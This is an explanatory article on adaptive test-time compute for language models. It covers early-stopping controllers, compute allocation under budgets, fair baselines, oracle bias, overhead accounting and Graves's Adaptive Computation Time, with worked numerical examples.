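# Testing adaptive test-time reasoning: synthetic tasks, real language models and null results

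## What adaptive reasoning methods do

Adaptive reasoning methods let a language model spend more computation on some questions than on others. Proving a theorem in number theory takes more work than naming the capital of Peru, so a model that spends the same amount on both will waste computation on the easy question or spend too little on the hard one. Researchers test these methods on synthetic tasks, which a program generates with known rules and difficulty, and on natural tasks, which come from human questions or work and whose difficulty nobody knows in advance. Clear gains on synthetic tasks have often shrunk or vanished on natural ones, and it is unclear whether the methods don't work there or the tests fail to detect their benefits.

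### From chain of thought to test-time compute

A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Reasoning on a Budget*, a survey of the field by Alomrani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), notes that a model typically runs through the same fixed number of layers for each token, however hard the question. A model that answers in a word or two therefore does little computation. To do more, it must write more or answer several times.

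Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write more before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps. The method puts a few worked demonstrations into the prompt. In a well-known one, reprinted in the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans of three balls each. A plain demonstration would give only the answer, eleven. The chain-of-thought version gives the steps first: Roger started with five balls, two cans of three make six, and five plus six is eleven. A model that has seen several such demonstrations tends to write out steps for a new question too.

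Reasoning models do this without the demonstrations. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate trace working through the task step by step, and warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally. OpenAI's o1, presented in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) in September 2024, made such models popular. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training recipe. The simplest model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 outputs for each training question. A program checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the proper tags, and training made the outputs that scored above their group's average more likely. The reward did not judge the reasoning itself or penalize length. Responses grew steadily longer during training.

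Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while answering, which researchers measure in tokens, samples, loops or money. Alomrani and colleagues distinguish sequential compute, where the model extends or revises one line of work, from parallel compute, where it produces several solutions and some procedure picks or combines them. They also separate methods that keep to a compute budget set by the user from methods that set the amount themselves, based on the question's difficulty or the model's confidence. To illustrate why adaptive methods might be useful, they give the example of a reasoning model that produces a long chain of thought for "1+1=?".

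### The stopping procedure, step by step

The controller is the part of an adaptive method that decides how much computation to use. Its role is easiest to see when a model is partway through a written chain of reasoning and the only choice is to stop or continue. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that make this choice in terms of four parts: a checkpoint function $S$, a verifier $\pi$, a stopping rule $G$ and an intervention $\tau$.

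1. The model reaches a checkpoint. The function $S$ takes the question $x$ and the reasoning so far, $r_t$, and returns 1 if this is a moment to check and 0 if it is not. In this example it returns 1 at every paragraph break.
2. The controller reads a signal, $u_t = \pi(x, r_t)$. Here the procedure briefly asks the model for a provisional answer at each checkpoint and counts how many such answers in a row agree. At the first break the model has only factored 360 into $2^3 \cdot 3^2 \cdot 5$, and the provisional answer is 18. At the next three breaks it is 24.
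3. The rule $G$ turns the signal into a decision. If the rule is "stop when three answers in a row agree", it fires at the fourth checkpoint.
4. The intervention $\tau$ ends the reasoning, usually by inserting the marker with which the model itself would have closed it.
5. The model writes its final answer, 24, from the question, the shortened reasoning and the marker.

If the rule never triggers, the model reasons until it finishes on its own or reaches a hard cap on tokens. Without the rule, the model in the example might have gone on to list all 24 divisors as a check.

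$u_t$ is the halting signal, and the signal and the rule together make up the controller. The number three in the rule is an adjustable threshold. Requiring only two matching answers would stop the model sooner and save more tokens, but with a greater risk of stopping while its answer is still wrong. Each threshold setting is an operating point, with its own accuracy and token use. The selection rule is the procedure that picks the setting on development data.

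The controller has access only to the reasoning so far, so it cannot determine whether the next paragraph would have corrected a mistake or introduced one. It also leaves the text before the stop unchanged, a property that Nguyen and colleagues call prefix-preserving. They distinguish such methods from those that shorten reasoning by changing it, such as NoWait, which suppresses the tokens that open a reflection. After the marker in step 4, a model may continue deriving and checking inside what should be its final answer, in which case stopping saves less than it seems to.

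Methods differ most in the signal they use to judge whether the model has reasoned enough. Some train a small classifier on the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes at each token anyway. Reading these takes little computation, but the classifier may not transfer to another model or type of task. Others use provisional answers, as in the example. These are easy to interpret, but generating them requires extra tokens at every checkpoint. They also need to be in a form that a program can compare, which is difficult for code because two correct programs can look quite different. Other signals don't need a complete answer, such as the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads it over many. Some methods instead prompt the model to judge whether it has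 reasoned enough.

### Loops, samples, modes and shared budgets

The same scheme fits methods that don't cut short a written chain of reasoning. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) lists looped Transformers among the learned forms of test-time scaling. A looped Transformer passes its internal state through the same block of layers repeatedly and leaves no text to inspect. One that solves mazes might extend the route by a few squares on each pass, so a small maze would need a handful of passes and a large one dozens. The checkpoint comes after each pass, the signal may be how little the state has changed since the previous pass, and the intervention is to read the answer from the current state. Graves proposed this sort of learned halting for recurrent networks in 2016.

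With parallel sampling, the controller sets how many answers to draw. A standard procedure draws, say, 40 answers to every question and takes the most common one. An adaptive version draws four, stops if they all agree, and otherwise keeps drawing until one answer is far enough ahead. Adaptive-Consistency, one of the methods in the taxonomy of Alomrani and colleagues, works roughly this way.

A controller can also decide once, before any reasoning starts. A router might send the question about Peru to a fast mode that answers directly and the number theory proof to a mode with high reasoning effort. This takes little compute, but the controller can use only the wording of the question, and a short question that looks easy can require a long calculation.

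All of these methods treat each question separately. When several questions share one budget, tokens used on one are unavailable for the others. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set this up as an exam in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*. The model sees 5, 10 or 20 questions with their point values and has one pool of reasoning tokens to spend on them in any order. They compare the task to the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Suppose the pool holds 10,000 tokens, question A is worth 10 points and needs 8,000 tokens, and questions B and C are worth 6 points each and need 4,000 tokens each. The best plan is to skip A, even though it is worth the most, and answer B and C for 12 points. A real model has to estimate how many tokens each question needs as it works, and drop a question when the estimate turns out to be badly wrong.

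### Where the idea comes from

Treating computation as something to decide about is older than language models. Russell and Wefald gave the idea a formal shape in 1991 under the name of rational metareasoning, which De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, restate. An agent holds beliefs $b$ about how good each possible action $a$ would be, with $U$ standing for the value of the outcome. It can take the best-looking action now, or first perform a computation $c$ that will move its beliefs to some $b'$. The value of that computation is

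$$VOC(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{P(b'|c)}\Big[\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[U(a')|b']-\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)|b]\Big]-\mathrm{cost}(c).$$

The value of a computation is how much it should improve the best available choice, minus a penalty for the resources it uses. The agent performs the computation with the highest value and stops when no computation has a positive value.

A small example shows how a controller would apply the formula. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, each check carries a penalty of 0.05, and a model holds two candidate answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A check would move these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 half the time, and to 0.3 and 0.7 the other half. Answering now yields 0.6 on average, while answering after the check yields the mean of 0.9 and 0.7, which is 0.8, so the check is worth 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.15. Now suppose a weaker check could move the first candidate only to 0.65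 or 0.55. The model would choose that candidate either way, so the check is worth −0.05. The model should therefore run the first check but not the second, even though its initial confidence is 0.6 in both cases. This is why confidence and entropy can be poor proxies for the value of computation. By the same reasoning, a controller should spend as little extra computation on a hopeless question as on a trivial one.

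De Sabbata and colleagues apply the formula to training. They score each chain of thought by how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty proportional to its length, and then fine-tune the model on the chains with above-average scores. Computing the score requires the correct answer, so the model cannot use it to decide when to stop reasoning at test time.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shaped later work on adaptive reasoning in language models. It sorted competition mathematics problems into five bins by difficulty and chose the best way to use a given compute budget for each bin. The options included revising one answer repeatedly, sampling many answers independently, and searching with the help of a verifier, a second model that scores solutions or their steps. The intuition was that the first attempt at an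 easy problem is usually on the right track and needs polishing, while a hard problem may need a different approach. Difficulty was defined relative to the model being tested. One version binned problems by how often that model solved them, and another used the average score from a learned verifier, because correct answers aren't available when the model is in use.

### Thinking budgets, effort levels and adaptive thinking

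Commercial developers first let users decide how much a model should reason. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet let them set a thinking budget in tokens. Google's *ThinkingConfig interface* documents the equivalent for Gemini models, an upper limit on thinking tokens. If the user sets no limit, the model determines the amount.

Named levels came into use alongside the numbers. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 defaulted to "medium", according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*; GPT-5.1 defaults to "none", so it does no reasoning unless the user asks for it. Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025) introduced a "thinking level" for Google's models in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*. Raschka writes that by July 2026 OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 in three sizes, each with five or six effort settings.

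Anthropic has gone furthest in dropping token budgets. It made effort the recommended control for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and marked token budgets for removal. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reject a manual budget with an error, according to *Adaptive thinking*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. They use adaptive thinking instead, in which the model judges how much reasoning each request needs and may skip it altogether. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists five effort levels for adaptive thinking, from "low", at which the model skips thinking on simple tasks, to "max", at which it always thinks, with no limit on depth. The software writes the chosen level into the prompt, so the model reads it as text.

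A token budget sets the same limit for every question, while an effort level lets the number of tokens vary from question to question. A current model at a single effort level is therefore already an adaptive method, and the mechanism that controls when it stops is somewhere inside the trained network. Outside experimenters can count the tokens the model uses, but they cannot observe its halting signal and can adjust the stopping threshold only in a few coarse steps.

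### Three meanings of "synthetic"

Researchers use "synthetic" for tests that have little in common beyond a program that generates them.

The most abstract tests contain no language model. The experimenter specifies the pay-offs and simulates a controller that acts on them. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses this kind of formal model. It treats reasoning as a sequence of decisions in which the state is the agent's current beliefs and each action is either to run a computation or to stop. The beliefs can be Beta distributions, which summarise how often each option has succeeded and failed so far, and one more simulated trial shifts them by a known amount. Such a test can show whether a rule is good when the signal is good. It leaves out the harder part of the job, because a controller for a real model has to infer the state of the reasoning from text, probabilities or hidden states,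 while a simulated controller is given the state directly.

A small network trained from scratch on one algorithmic task, such as adding binary numbers or solving mazes, has to produce its own signal, and it can learn when to halt as part of its training. A program sets the length of the numbers or the size of the maze, so the experimenter knows roughly how many steps each instance needs. The network lacks what a language model gets from pretraining on a vast body of text: factual knowledge, habits of writing, and the ability to guess a plausible answer without working it out. The test questions also usually come from the same generator as the training questions, so a signal that works on them has not been tested on anything unfamiliar except, at most, larger instances.

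Generated puzzles given to a pretrained model come closest to ordinary use. In the countdown game, which Snell and colleagues give as an example of a simple problem that may require search, the player combines a handful of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. ProofWriter, one of the datasets that De Sabbata and colleagues train on, asks whether a conclusion follows from premises in plain English. These puzzles test a real model with real signals, but the questions are complete and unambiguous, they require no outside facts, and a program can score every answer. The generator's count of the steps in a proof may also misstate how hard the proof is for the model. A model that met thousands of similar proofs in pretraining may find a six-step proof easy but struggle with a two-step proof in unfamiliar wording.

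## Baselines, budgets and the cost of deciding

An adaptive method is worth using if it beats the same model running without adaptation on the same total compute. Whether a test shows this depends on which non-adaptive policy serves as the baseline and whether the total includes the compute the method uses to decide how to adapt.

### The allocation problem

Let $b(x)$ be the budget that a controller gives to question $x$, $\mathrm{Acc}(x,b)$ the probability that the model answers the question correctly with budget $b$, and $C(b)$ the cost of that budget. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem as

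$$\max_{b(\cdot)}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Acc}(x,b(x))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_x\big[C(b(x))\big]\le B.$$

The limit $B$ applies to the average, so compute saved on one question can go to another. Zhai and colleagues set a penalty $\lambda$ on each unit of compute and give each question the budget $b$ that maximises $\mathrm{Acc}(x,b)-\lambda C(b)$. The penalty has the same role as the cost term in rational metareasoning. Raising $\lambda$ never increases total compute, so a binary search can find the value that meets the limit.

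In their data on competition mathematics, DeepSeek-V3 averaged about two samples per question when the penalty per sample was 0.021. At that penalty, an extra sample is justified only if it adds at least 2.1 percentage points of accuracy. Suppose a majority vote over 16 samples raises accuracy on a question from 35% to 90%. The 15 extra samples add 55 points, well above the 31.5 needed to justify them. If they added only 15 points, the question should get fewer samples.

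Zhai and colleagues describe their work as the first to formalise the problem this way. In 2025, *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* had already compared giving every question an equal budget with dividing the same total adaptively.

An adaptive method moves samples between questions, which helps only if some questions benefit more than others from extra samples. The controller must also predict which questions those are, and the gain from moving samples must outweigh the compute used for the prediction.

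### A worked example

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and the model gets 90% of them right at any budget. On the other half, accuracy rises in a straight line from 20% with 1 unit of compute to 60% with 4 units. A fixed budget of 2.5 units per question gives 40% on the hard questions and 65% overall. A perfect controller gives each easy question 1 unit and each hard question 4 units. It also uses 2.5 units on average but scores 75%, so the headroom is 10 points.

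A controller that sorts each question correctly with probability $q=0.7$ gives 4 units to 70% of the hard questions and, by mistake, to 30% of the easy ones, so it still uses an average of 2.5 units per question. It scores $0.7\times 60+0.3\times 20=48\%$ on the hard questions and 69% overall.

To get a general formula, let $h$ be the share of hard questions and $R$ the rise in accuracy on them between the low and the high budget. On hard questions the controller scores $20\%+qR$ and the fixed budget scores $20\%+R/2$. The easy questions come out the same either way, so

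$$\text{gain}=h\,\big(q-\tfrac12\big)\,R.$$

Here the gain is $0.5\times 0.2\times 40=4$ points. At $q=\tfrac12$ the controller chooses at random and gains nothing. The formula assumes equal numbers of easy and hard questions. With any other mix, the controller's average spending is no longer 2.5 units, so the baseline's budget must change to match, and the gain becomes $2h(1-h)(q-\tfrac12)R$. If only a tenth of the questions are hard, even a perfect controller gains just 3.6 points.

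Suppose next that accuracy on the hard questions rises by only 10 points, from 20% to 30%. The same controller, sorting questions equally well, now gains 1 point. If deciding uses 0.25 units per question, the fixed-budget baseline should get those units too, for a total of 2.75. It then scores 25.8% on the hard questions against the controller's 27%, and the overall gain falls to about 0.6 points, or roughly one more correct answer on a benchmark of 200 questions.

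The same overhead would have reduced the original 4-point gain to 2.3 points. With linear returns, the overhead removes the same fraction of the gain however large the rise is. This controller breaks even when deciding uses 0.6 units per question.

### Difficulty and returns

Many controllers estimate how difficult a question is and give harder questions more compute. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) explains when this goes wrong. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, an extra attempt after the first $k$ raises the chance of at least one success by $p(1-p)^k$. A fourth attempt adds 10.5 percentage points for a question with $p=0.25$, but only about 1 point if $p=0.01$ and 0.1 points if $p=0.9$. The best allocation therefore gives the most attempts to questions of medium difficulty and none to questions that are hopeless at the available budget.

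Bae tested several published rules on stored answers, with an average of 16 attempts per question. The best of them gives each question enough attempts to reach a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Meta's Llama-3-70B succeeded on 48% of single attempts, and the rule captured 74% of the gain that an oracle achieved over equal allocation. With Pythia-1.4B, a small, older model that succeeded on 1.3% of attempts, the oracle gained 8.4 points and the rule captured none of that gain. Every rule had the true success rates, so the shortfall came from how the rule allocated attempts rather than from errors in estimating difficulty.

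Zhai and colleagues found the same pattern with majority voting. Going from 1 to 16 samples added 7 to 9 points on MATH questions of difficulty level 3, compared with 5 to 7 points at level 2 and 3 to 4 at level 4. Even with an average of three samples available per question, their oracle assigned a single sample to 63–69% of the questions.

Taking more samples can also lower accuracy under majority voting, because when a model's most common answer is wrong, more votes make that answer more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting over 64 samples instead of taking one lowered Qwen2.5-7B's expected accuracy on 57% of the questions. Its average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, because accuracy on a few questions rose a great deal.

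### Choosing the baselines

Researchers learned to insist on equal budgets after some methods' gains turned out to come from extra compute. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared majority voting with multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model discuss a question over several rounds, and with Reflexion, in which a model criticises its failed attempts and tries again. Each method could use up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Debate used 18 queries and Reflexion up to 19. Majority voting regularly did better than the other methods on every dataset except HotpotQA, where it did equally well.

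Under a shared compute limit, one method may use the full amount and another only half. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) corrects for this by measuring how much compute each method used and comparing its accuracy with that of repeated sampling at exactly the same amount. Reflexion and the similar method Self-Refine were still less accurate than repeated sampling, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

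The fixed-budget baseline should be the best fixed setting the experimenter can find that uses the same average compute as the method. If that average falls between two available settings, as it often does, the experimenter can match it by randomly assigning questions to one setting or the other. Bahuguna tested a controller that draws eight answers, stops if at least 75% of them agree, and otherwise votes over 64. With Qwen2.5-7B it used 40.4 samples per question on average and scored 36.8%. Fixed voting scored 36.2% with 32 samples and 36.9% with 64, and Bahuguna computed no baseline with matched compute. Giving 64 samples to a random 26% of the questions and 32 to the rest would also average 40.4 samples and would score about 36.4%. The controller's lead over this baseline is 0.4 points, or less than one question out of 198.

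Random allocation also separates the benefit of choosing the right questions for extra samples from the benefit of using several budgets. Under majority voting, a second sample adds compute but no accuracy, because there is no majority when two samples disagree, whereas four samples can improve accuracy. A mixture of one-sample and four-sample questions may therefore beat a fixed budget of two samples per question, even if the budgets are assigned at random.

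A controller that relies on a trained signal should also be compared with one that uses an untrained signal. In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, Pagadala (2026) trained a small classifier for Ouro-1.4B, a looped language model with four loops, to predict after each loop whether the model's choice of answer would still change. Under the study's main selection rule, the classifier saved 5.3 percentage points more of the loop budget than the model's built-in stopping gate, but another selection rule reversed that ranking.

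An untrained rule that stopped once the probabilities of the answer options changed little from one loop to the next did about as well as the classifier. The classifier saved 0.1 points more than this rule, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to +0.7. Pagadala does not claim that the two are equivalent, but the test gave no evidence that training the classifier was worthwhile. Comparing the classifier with the built-in gate alone would have suggested that it was.

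Tasks with a reliable checker, such as unit tests for code, need a baseline other than equal allocation. In practice, a model can stop working on a question as soon as an attempt passes, but equal allocation keeps using compute on it. Bae instead uses a round-robin, which gives each unsolved question one attempt in turn. An adaptive method that beats only equal allocation may owe its whole advantage to the checker.

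### Oracles and luck

The oracle's margin over the best fixed budget is the most any controller could gain. If the margin is small, a better halting signal can help only slightly. If it is large and a controller captures little of it, the problem is the controller's signal or rule. But an oracle that chooses among noisy attempts tends to exaggerate the margin, because some attempts succeed by luck rather than because of their budget.

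Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly at each of three budgets. The choice of budget makes no difference, so the true headroom is zero. An oracle that counts the question as solved if any of the three attempts is correct will still score $1-0.6^3=78\%$. The oracle in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of early-stopping methods can have this problem because it picks the smallest budget that produced a correct answer in the recorded run.

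*Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) calls a hindsight oracle over many options a "multiple-comparisons trap". On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, a search found ways of running the model that seemed to work, but two thirds of them failed when the answer options appeared in a new order. The paper proposes running every option twice and counting it only if both runs succeed. In the example above, this stricter oracle scores $1-(1-0.4^2)^3=41\%$, close to the truth. The correction weakens as the number of options grows, and with ten budgets instead of three the oracle would score 83%.

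Another remedy is to choose the budget on half of the samples and measure accuracy on the other half. Bahuguna did this for an oracle that picks the best number of votes for each question. When the same samples were used for both steps, the oracle scored 14 points above a single answer for Qwen2.5-7B and 17 points above it for Llama-3-8B. Splitting the samples reduced these gains by 2.2 and 2.6 points, respectively. The split left too few samples to test the largest budget, and a further check estimated the overstatement at 4 to 5 points. The remaining gain of 10 to 14 points is far more than the controller achieved.

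The share of the oracle's gain that a controller captures also depends on the baseline. Bahuguna's controller captured 18% of the gain over a single answer for Qwen and 23% for Llama, but most of that came from voting, which a fixed budget also provides. With 64-sample voting as the baseline, the shares were 0.8% and −1.6%, with very wide intervals. This second comparison also used a simpler oracle and the 151 questions reserved for the main test. The voting baseline is better suited to testing whether adapting helps.

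### Counting the full cost

A method that stops a chain of thought early may still generate a lot of text that never reaches the user. Nguyen and colleagues count the total for method $m$ on question $i$ as

$$C_{m,i}=C^{\text{reason}}_{m,i}+C^{\text{answer}}_{m,i}+C^{\text{probe}}_{m,i}+C^{\text{temp}}_{m,i}.$$

A method's total token count is the sum of the tokens in its reasoning, its final answer, its checks on whether to stop, and any provisional answers. For a multiple-choice question, 20 checks of 20 tokens each add only 400 tokens to a reasoning chain of 10,000. Nguyen and colleagues found that answers to programming problems averaged around 600 tokens, so 20 complete provisional programs would add about 12,000 tokens, more than the chain itself. For this reason, they left methods that need complete provisional answers out of their main coding comparison.

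Counting only generated tokens understates the computation, because the model also has to read its input at each check. It can usually reuse stored results for text it has already processed (the KV cache), but only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text. The original version of DTSR, a method that asks the model whether it has reasoned enough, put the question into a fresh prompt and so lost the cache. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by moving the check to the end of the existing text. Their figures leave out the overhead of storing and loading the cache, which favours methods that check often.

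Token counts are also a poor measure of waiting time. A server can generate 40 answers in parallel in about the time the longest one takes. A controller that draws four, compares them and then draws more has to wait at every round, even if it uses fewer tokens in total. Theoretical savings may also be absent from the software people run. According to Pagadala, the released code for Ouro always computes all four loops and then picks which loop's output to use, so its early exit saves no compute.

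Pagadala reports the saving from stopping early both before and after overhead. If a question stops after loop $e$ of four, the gross saving is $1-e/4$. The net saving subtracts the time spent scoring the answer options at each loop where the model continues and running the classifier at each loop where it makes a decision. On OpenBookQA, one of the test sets, each scoring took 3.6% of a loop's running time and each classifier run took 1.4%. A question that stops after the second loop has one extra scoring and two classifier runs, so its saving falls from 50% to 48.4%. Across the three main test sets, the overhead reduced the classifier's lead over the built-in gate from 5.3 to 3.8 points.

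A signal can easily take more compute than it saves. Bae examined this with a perfect checker and an average of 16 attempts per question. With Pythia-1.4B, round-robin solved 14% of the MATH problems, while a controller that knew how often a related model had solved each problem solved about 27%. Bae then added noise to this information and measured its rank correlation with the true success rates, where 1 means that both rank the problems in the same order.

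| Rank correlation of the signal | Gain over round-robin (points) |
|---:|---:|
| 0.93 | +12.2 |
| 0.67 | +4.2 |
| 0.42 | +0.6 |
| 0.29 | −0.8 |

Difficulty ratings that Gemini and Claude gave after reading the problems had a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.40 for the Pythia models. Using such ratings as the signal on the hard workloads gained at most 1.7 points. Drawing 16 samples from a smaller model to estimate difficulty lost between 1.7 and 4.2 points once those samples were counted against the budget. The useful signal used none of the budget only because the related model had already attempted the same problems. This is the case when a laboratory reruns a benchmark, but not when a user asks a new question.

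### Replaying stored answers

In most of these comparisons, the experimenters let the model reason to the end, store the output, and work out afterwards where each controller would have stopped. This takes less compute than a separate run for every method and threshold. It also gives all controllers the same text, so none can score better just because its chain of thought happened to go well.

Replay is valid only if the controller uses no information from beyond the point it has reached and does not alter the reasoning before it stops. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use replay only for prefix-preserving methods, and they generate a new final answer from the shortened reasoning at each chosen stopping point. Methods that change the reasoning, such as NoWait, need a live run, as does a model that reasons differently because its prompt states a budget.

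Repeated sampling requires independent attempts. Bae drew on up to 10,000 stored answers per problem. These closely represent what the model would produce if asked again, but they cannot represent a second attempt that uses feedback from the first.

Pagadala checked his replay against real early stopping. He ran three controllers on 600 development questions and compared all 1,800 decisions with those from the stored data. The stopping loop, the chosen answer and its correctness matched every time. Some underlying numbers differed slightly between runs on the same graphics processor, but not enough to change a decision. The check supports the accuracy figures, but the savings are still estimates based on the number of loops skipped, and Pagadala makes no claim about running time.

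### A test of constrained allocation

Zhai and colleagues tested their solution to the allocation problem on 200 MATH questions and 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They collected 48 answers per question and estimated the accuracy of majority voting with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 samples. They used these estimates to calculate the best budget for each question under a given penalty on compute. They then trained a set of decision trees to predict that budget from 16 features, most of them simple properties of the question's text, such as its length and whether it contains a fraction.

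The table gives accuracy on MATH with a target of three samples per question, and the average number of samples used in brackets.

| Model | Fixed | Random | By prompt length | Learned controller | Oracle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.7% (2.00) | 53.4% (2.98) | 52.9% (3.02) | 57.5% (2.73) | 58.6% (3.02) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.4% (2.00) | 48.7% (2.98) | 48.5% (3.02) | 52.6% (2.85) | 53.8% (3.02) |
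| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.1% (2.00) | 51.5% (2.98) | 50.3% (3.02) | 55.4% (2.58) | 56.8% (2.84) |

The controller beat the fixed budget by 5 to 6 points, but the fixed budget used only two of its three samples because three was not an available setting. The controller beat random allocation, which used nearly its full budget, by about 4 points. Giving longer questions more samples did slightly worse than random allocation.

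With a target of two samples, the fixed baseline did use its full budget, and the controller scored 3.8 to 5.0 points higher. The baseline was still weak. For DeepSeek-V3, voting over two samples scored 51.7%, compared with 51.8% for a single answer, so the second sample did not improve the score.

On GSM8K, where the model already answered 94.6% of the questions correctly, the controller reached 96.5% with 1.68 samples. Allocation by prompt length reached 96.2% but used about three samples.

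These gains may not hold fully on new questions. In the main results, the controller chose the same budget as the oracle 91–99% of the time. In a separate comparison over ten random splits of the MATH data, it matched the oracle 82% of the time, while always choosing one sample matched it 75% of the time. The main figures seem to include the training questions. Zhai and colleagues trained on 80% of the questions, and a controller that matched the oracle on all of those and on 82% of the rest would match it 96% of the time overall. Accuracy in the main results also varied by at most 0.2 points between training runs, compared with 2.1 points across the random splits, which fits this explanation.

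Part of the gain may also have come from information that a controller would not have in practice. The paper's ranking of the most useful features includes one called "single_pass_acc", which is not in its list of the 16 features. If this is the model's measured accuracy with a single sample, computing it requires the correct answer.

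## What synthetic tests show

Adaptive computation has had its clearest successes on synthetic tasks, where researchers can also check whether a gain came from adapting the computation or simply from doing more of it.

### What a generator provides

The experimenter sets the difficulty of a generated task, and so can train a network to add short binary numbers and then test it on much longer ones. Scoring can require every digit of the sum to be right, which makes a lucky guess on a long sum very unlikely. The experimenter can also generate unlimited new questions, so a model cannot have memorised the answers.

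Some generated tasks also require a known amount of computation. *RELIC*, by Petty, Hu and colleagues, gives a language model a grammar, which is a list of rules for building strings of symbols, and asks whether the rules can produce a particular string. Standard algorithms take time proportional to $G\ell^3$, where $G$ is the number of rules and $\ell$ is the length of the string, so a string twice as long takes about eight times as much computation. Researchers can therefore check whether a model's token use grows at the same rate, which they could not do for a task with no known amount of computation, such as a question about contract law. Some generators also supply the steps of a solution, such as the route through a maze, so a program can check the written reasoning as well as the answer.

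Exact scoring can still mark correct answers as mistakes, for example when a maze has several shortest routes and the program accepts only one. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) uses a set of mazes with this problem and adds a second set in which every maze has one solution. Difficulty can also be measured in more than one way. The same paper ranks 42,023 Sudoku boards by the number of blank cells and, separately, by how much backtracking they require. A board with many blanks may need little backtracking, so a controller can track one measure of difficulty but not the other.

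### Adaptive Computation Time, step by step

A recurrent network normally updates its internal state once for each input in a sequence. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes a method, ACT, that lets the network update its state several times before moving to the next input.

1. The network updates its state $s^n$ and computes a provisional output $y^n$.
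2. A halting unit turns the state into a number between 0 and 1, $h^n=\sigma(W_h s^n+b_h)$.
3. The network adds up these numbers and stops at the first update where the total reaches $1-\epsilon$, with $\epsilon=0.01$.
4. The final output is a weighted average of the provisional ones. Each weight is the halting number for that update, except that the last update gets whatever remains, $R$, so that the weights sum to 1.

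Suppose the halting numbers are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The running totals are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.3, so the network stops after the third update and gives the three outputs weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

Without a charge for computation, the network would tend to go on as long as it could. Graves therefore added a "ponder cost" to the training loss:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}=\mathcal{L}+\tau\sum_t\big(N(t)+R(t)\big),$$

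where $N(t)$ is the number of updates on input $t$. In the example the cost for the input is $3+0.3=3.3$. Because $N$ changes in whole steps, training cannot reduce it gradually. It reduces $R$ instead, by raising the halting numbers of the earlier updates. If the first two numbers grow until they sum to 0.99, the third update disappears. The penalty $\tau$ sets the price of computation, and Graves found the network's behaviour quite sensitive to it.

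Graves also tried penalizing the expected number of updates, but training produced networks that kept the penalty low without stopping early. These networks put nearly all of the halting probability on the first update and continued computing. They then made the last output so large that it dominated the average despite its tiny weight.

### Four synthetic tasks and one natural one

Graves trained 20 networks for each value of the penalty. In the parity task, a network receives 64 numbers at once and decides whether they contain an odd number of ones. Networks without ACT were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ACT networks with a penalty of 0.03 or less had a mean error below 5%. In the logic task, which applies up to ten logic gates in a row to a pair of bits, error fell from about 20% to almost nothing. ACT networks solved the addition task perfectly at every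 penalty Graves tried. Sorting error fell less, from about 12% to 6%, and the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation.

Networks often used more updates on harder problems. In the more successful parity networks, the number of updates grew roughly linearly with problem length, and the most efficient addition networks used about one update per digit. On the logic task, however, some networks took more than ten updates to evaluate a single gate, the easiest case in the set.

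The natural-data task was to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. Error rates were fairly similar with and without ACT, and the networks made few extra updates. They made more updates at spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops, but no extra updates on random identification numbers. A controller based on entropy would have made more updates on those numbers, because the next digit is hard to predict. ACT's sensible placement of updates brought no large gain, because further updates added little accuracy anywhere in the text.

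Graves acknowledged that he had designed the parity, logic and addition tasks to favour ACT. Each puts a sequence into a single input, so the network needs several updates to process it.

### The same number of updates for every input

The parity comparison has a weak baseline. Without ACT, the network receives the whole problem in one input and updates once, so it never uses its recurrent connection and amounts to a network with one hidden layer. ACT both allows more than one update and lets the number of updates vary.

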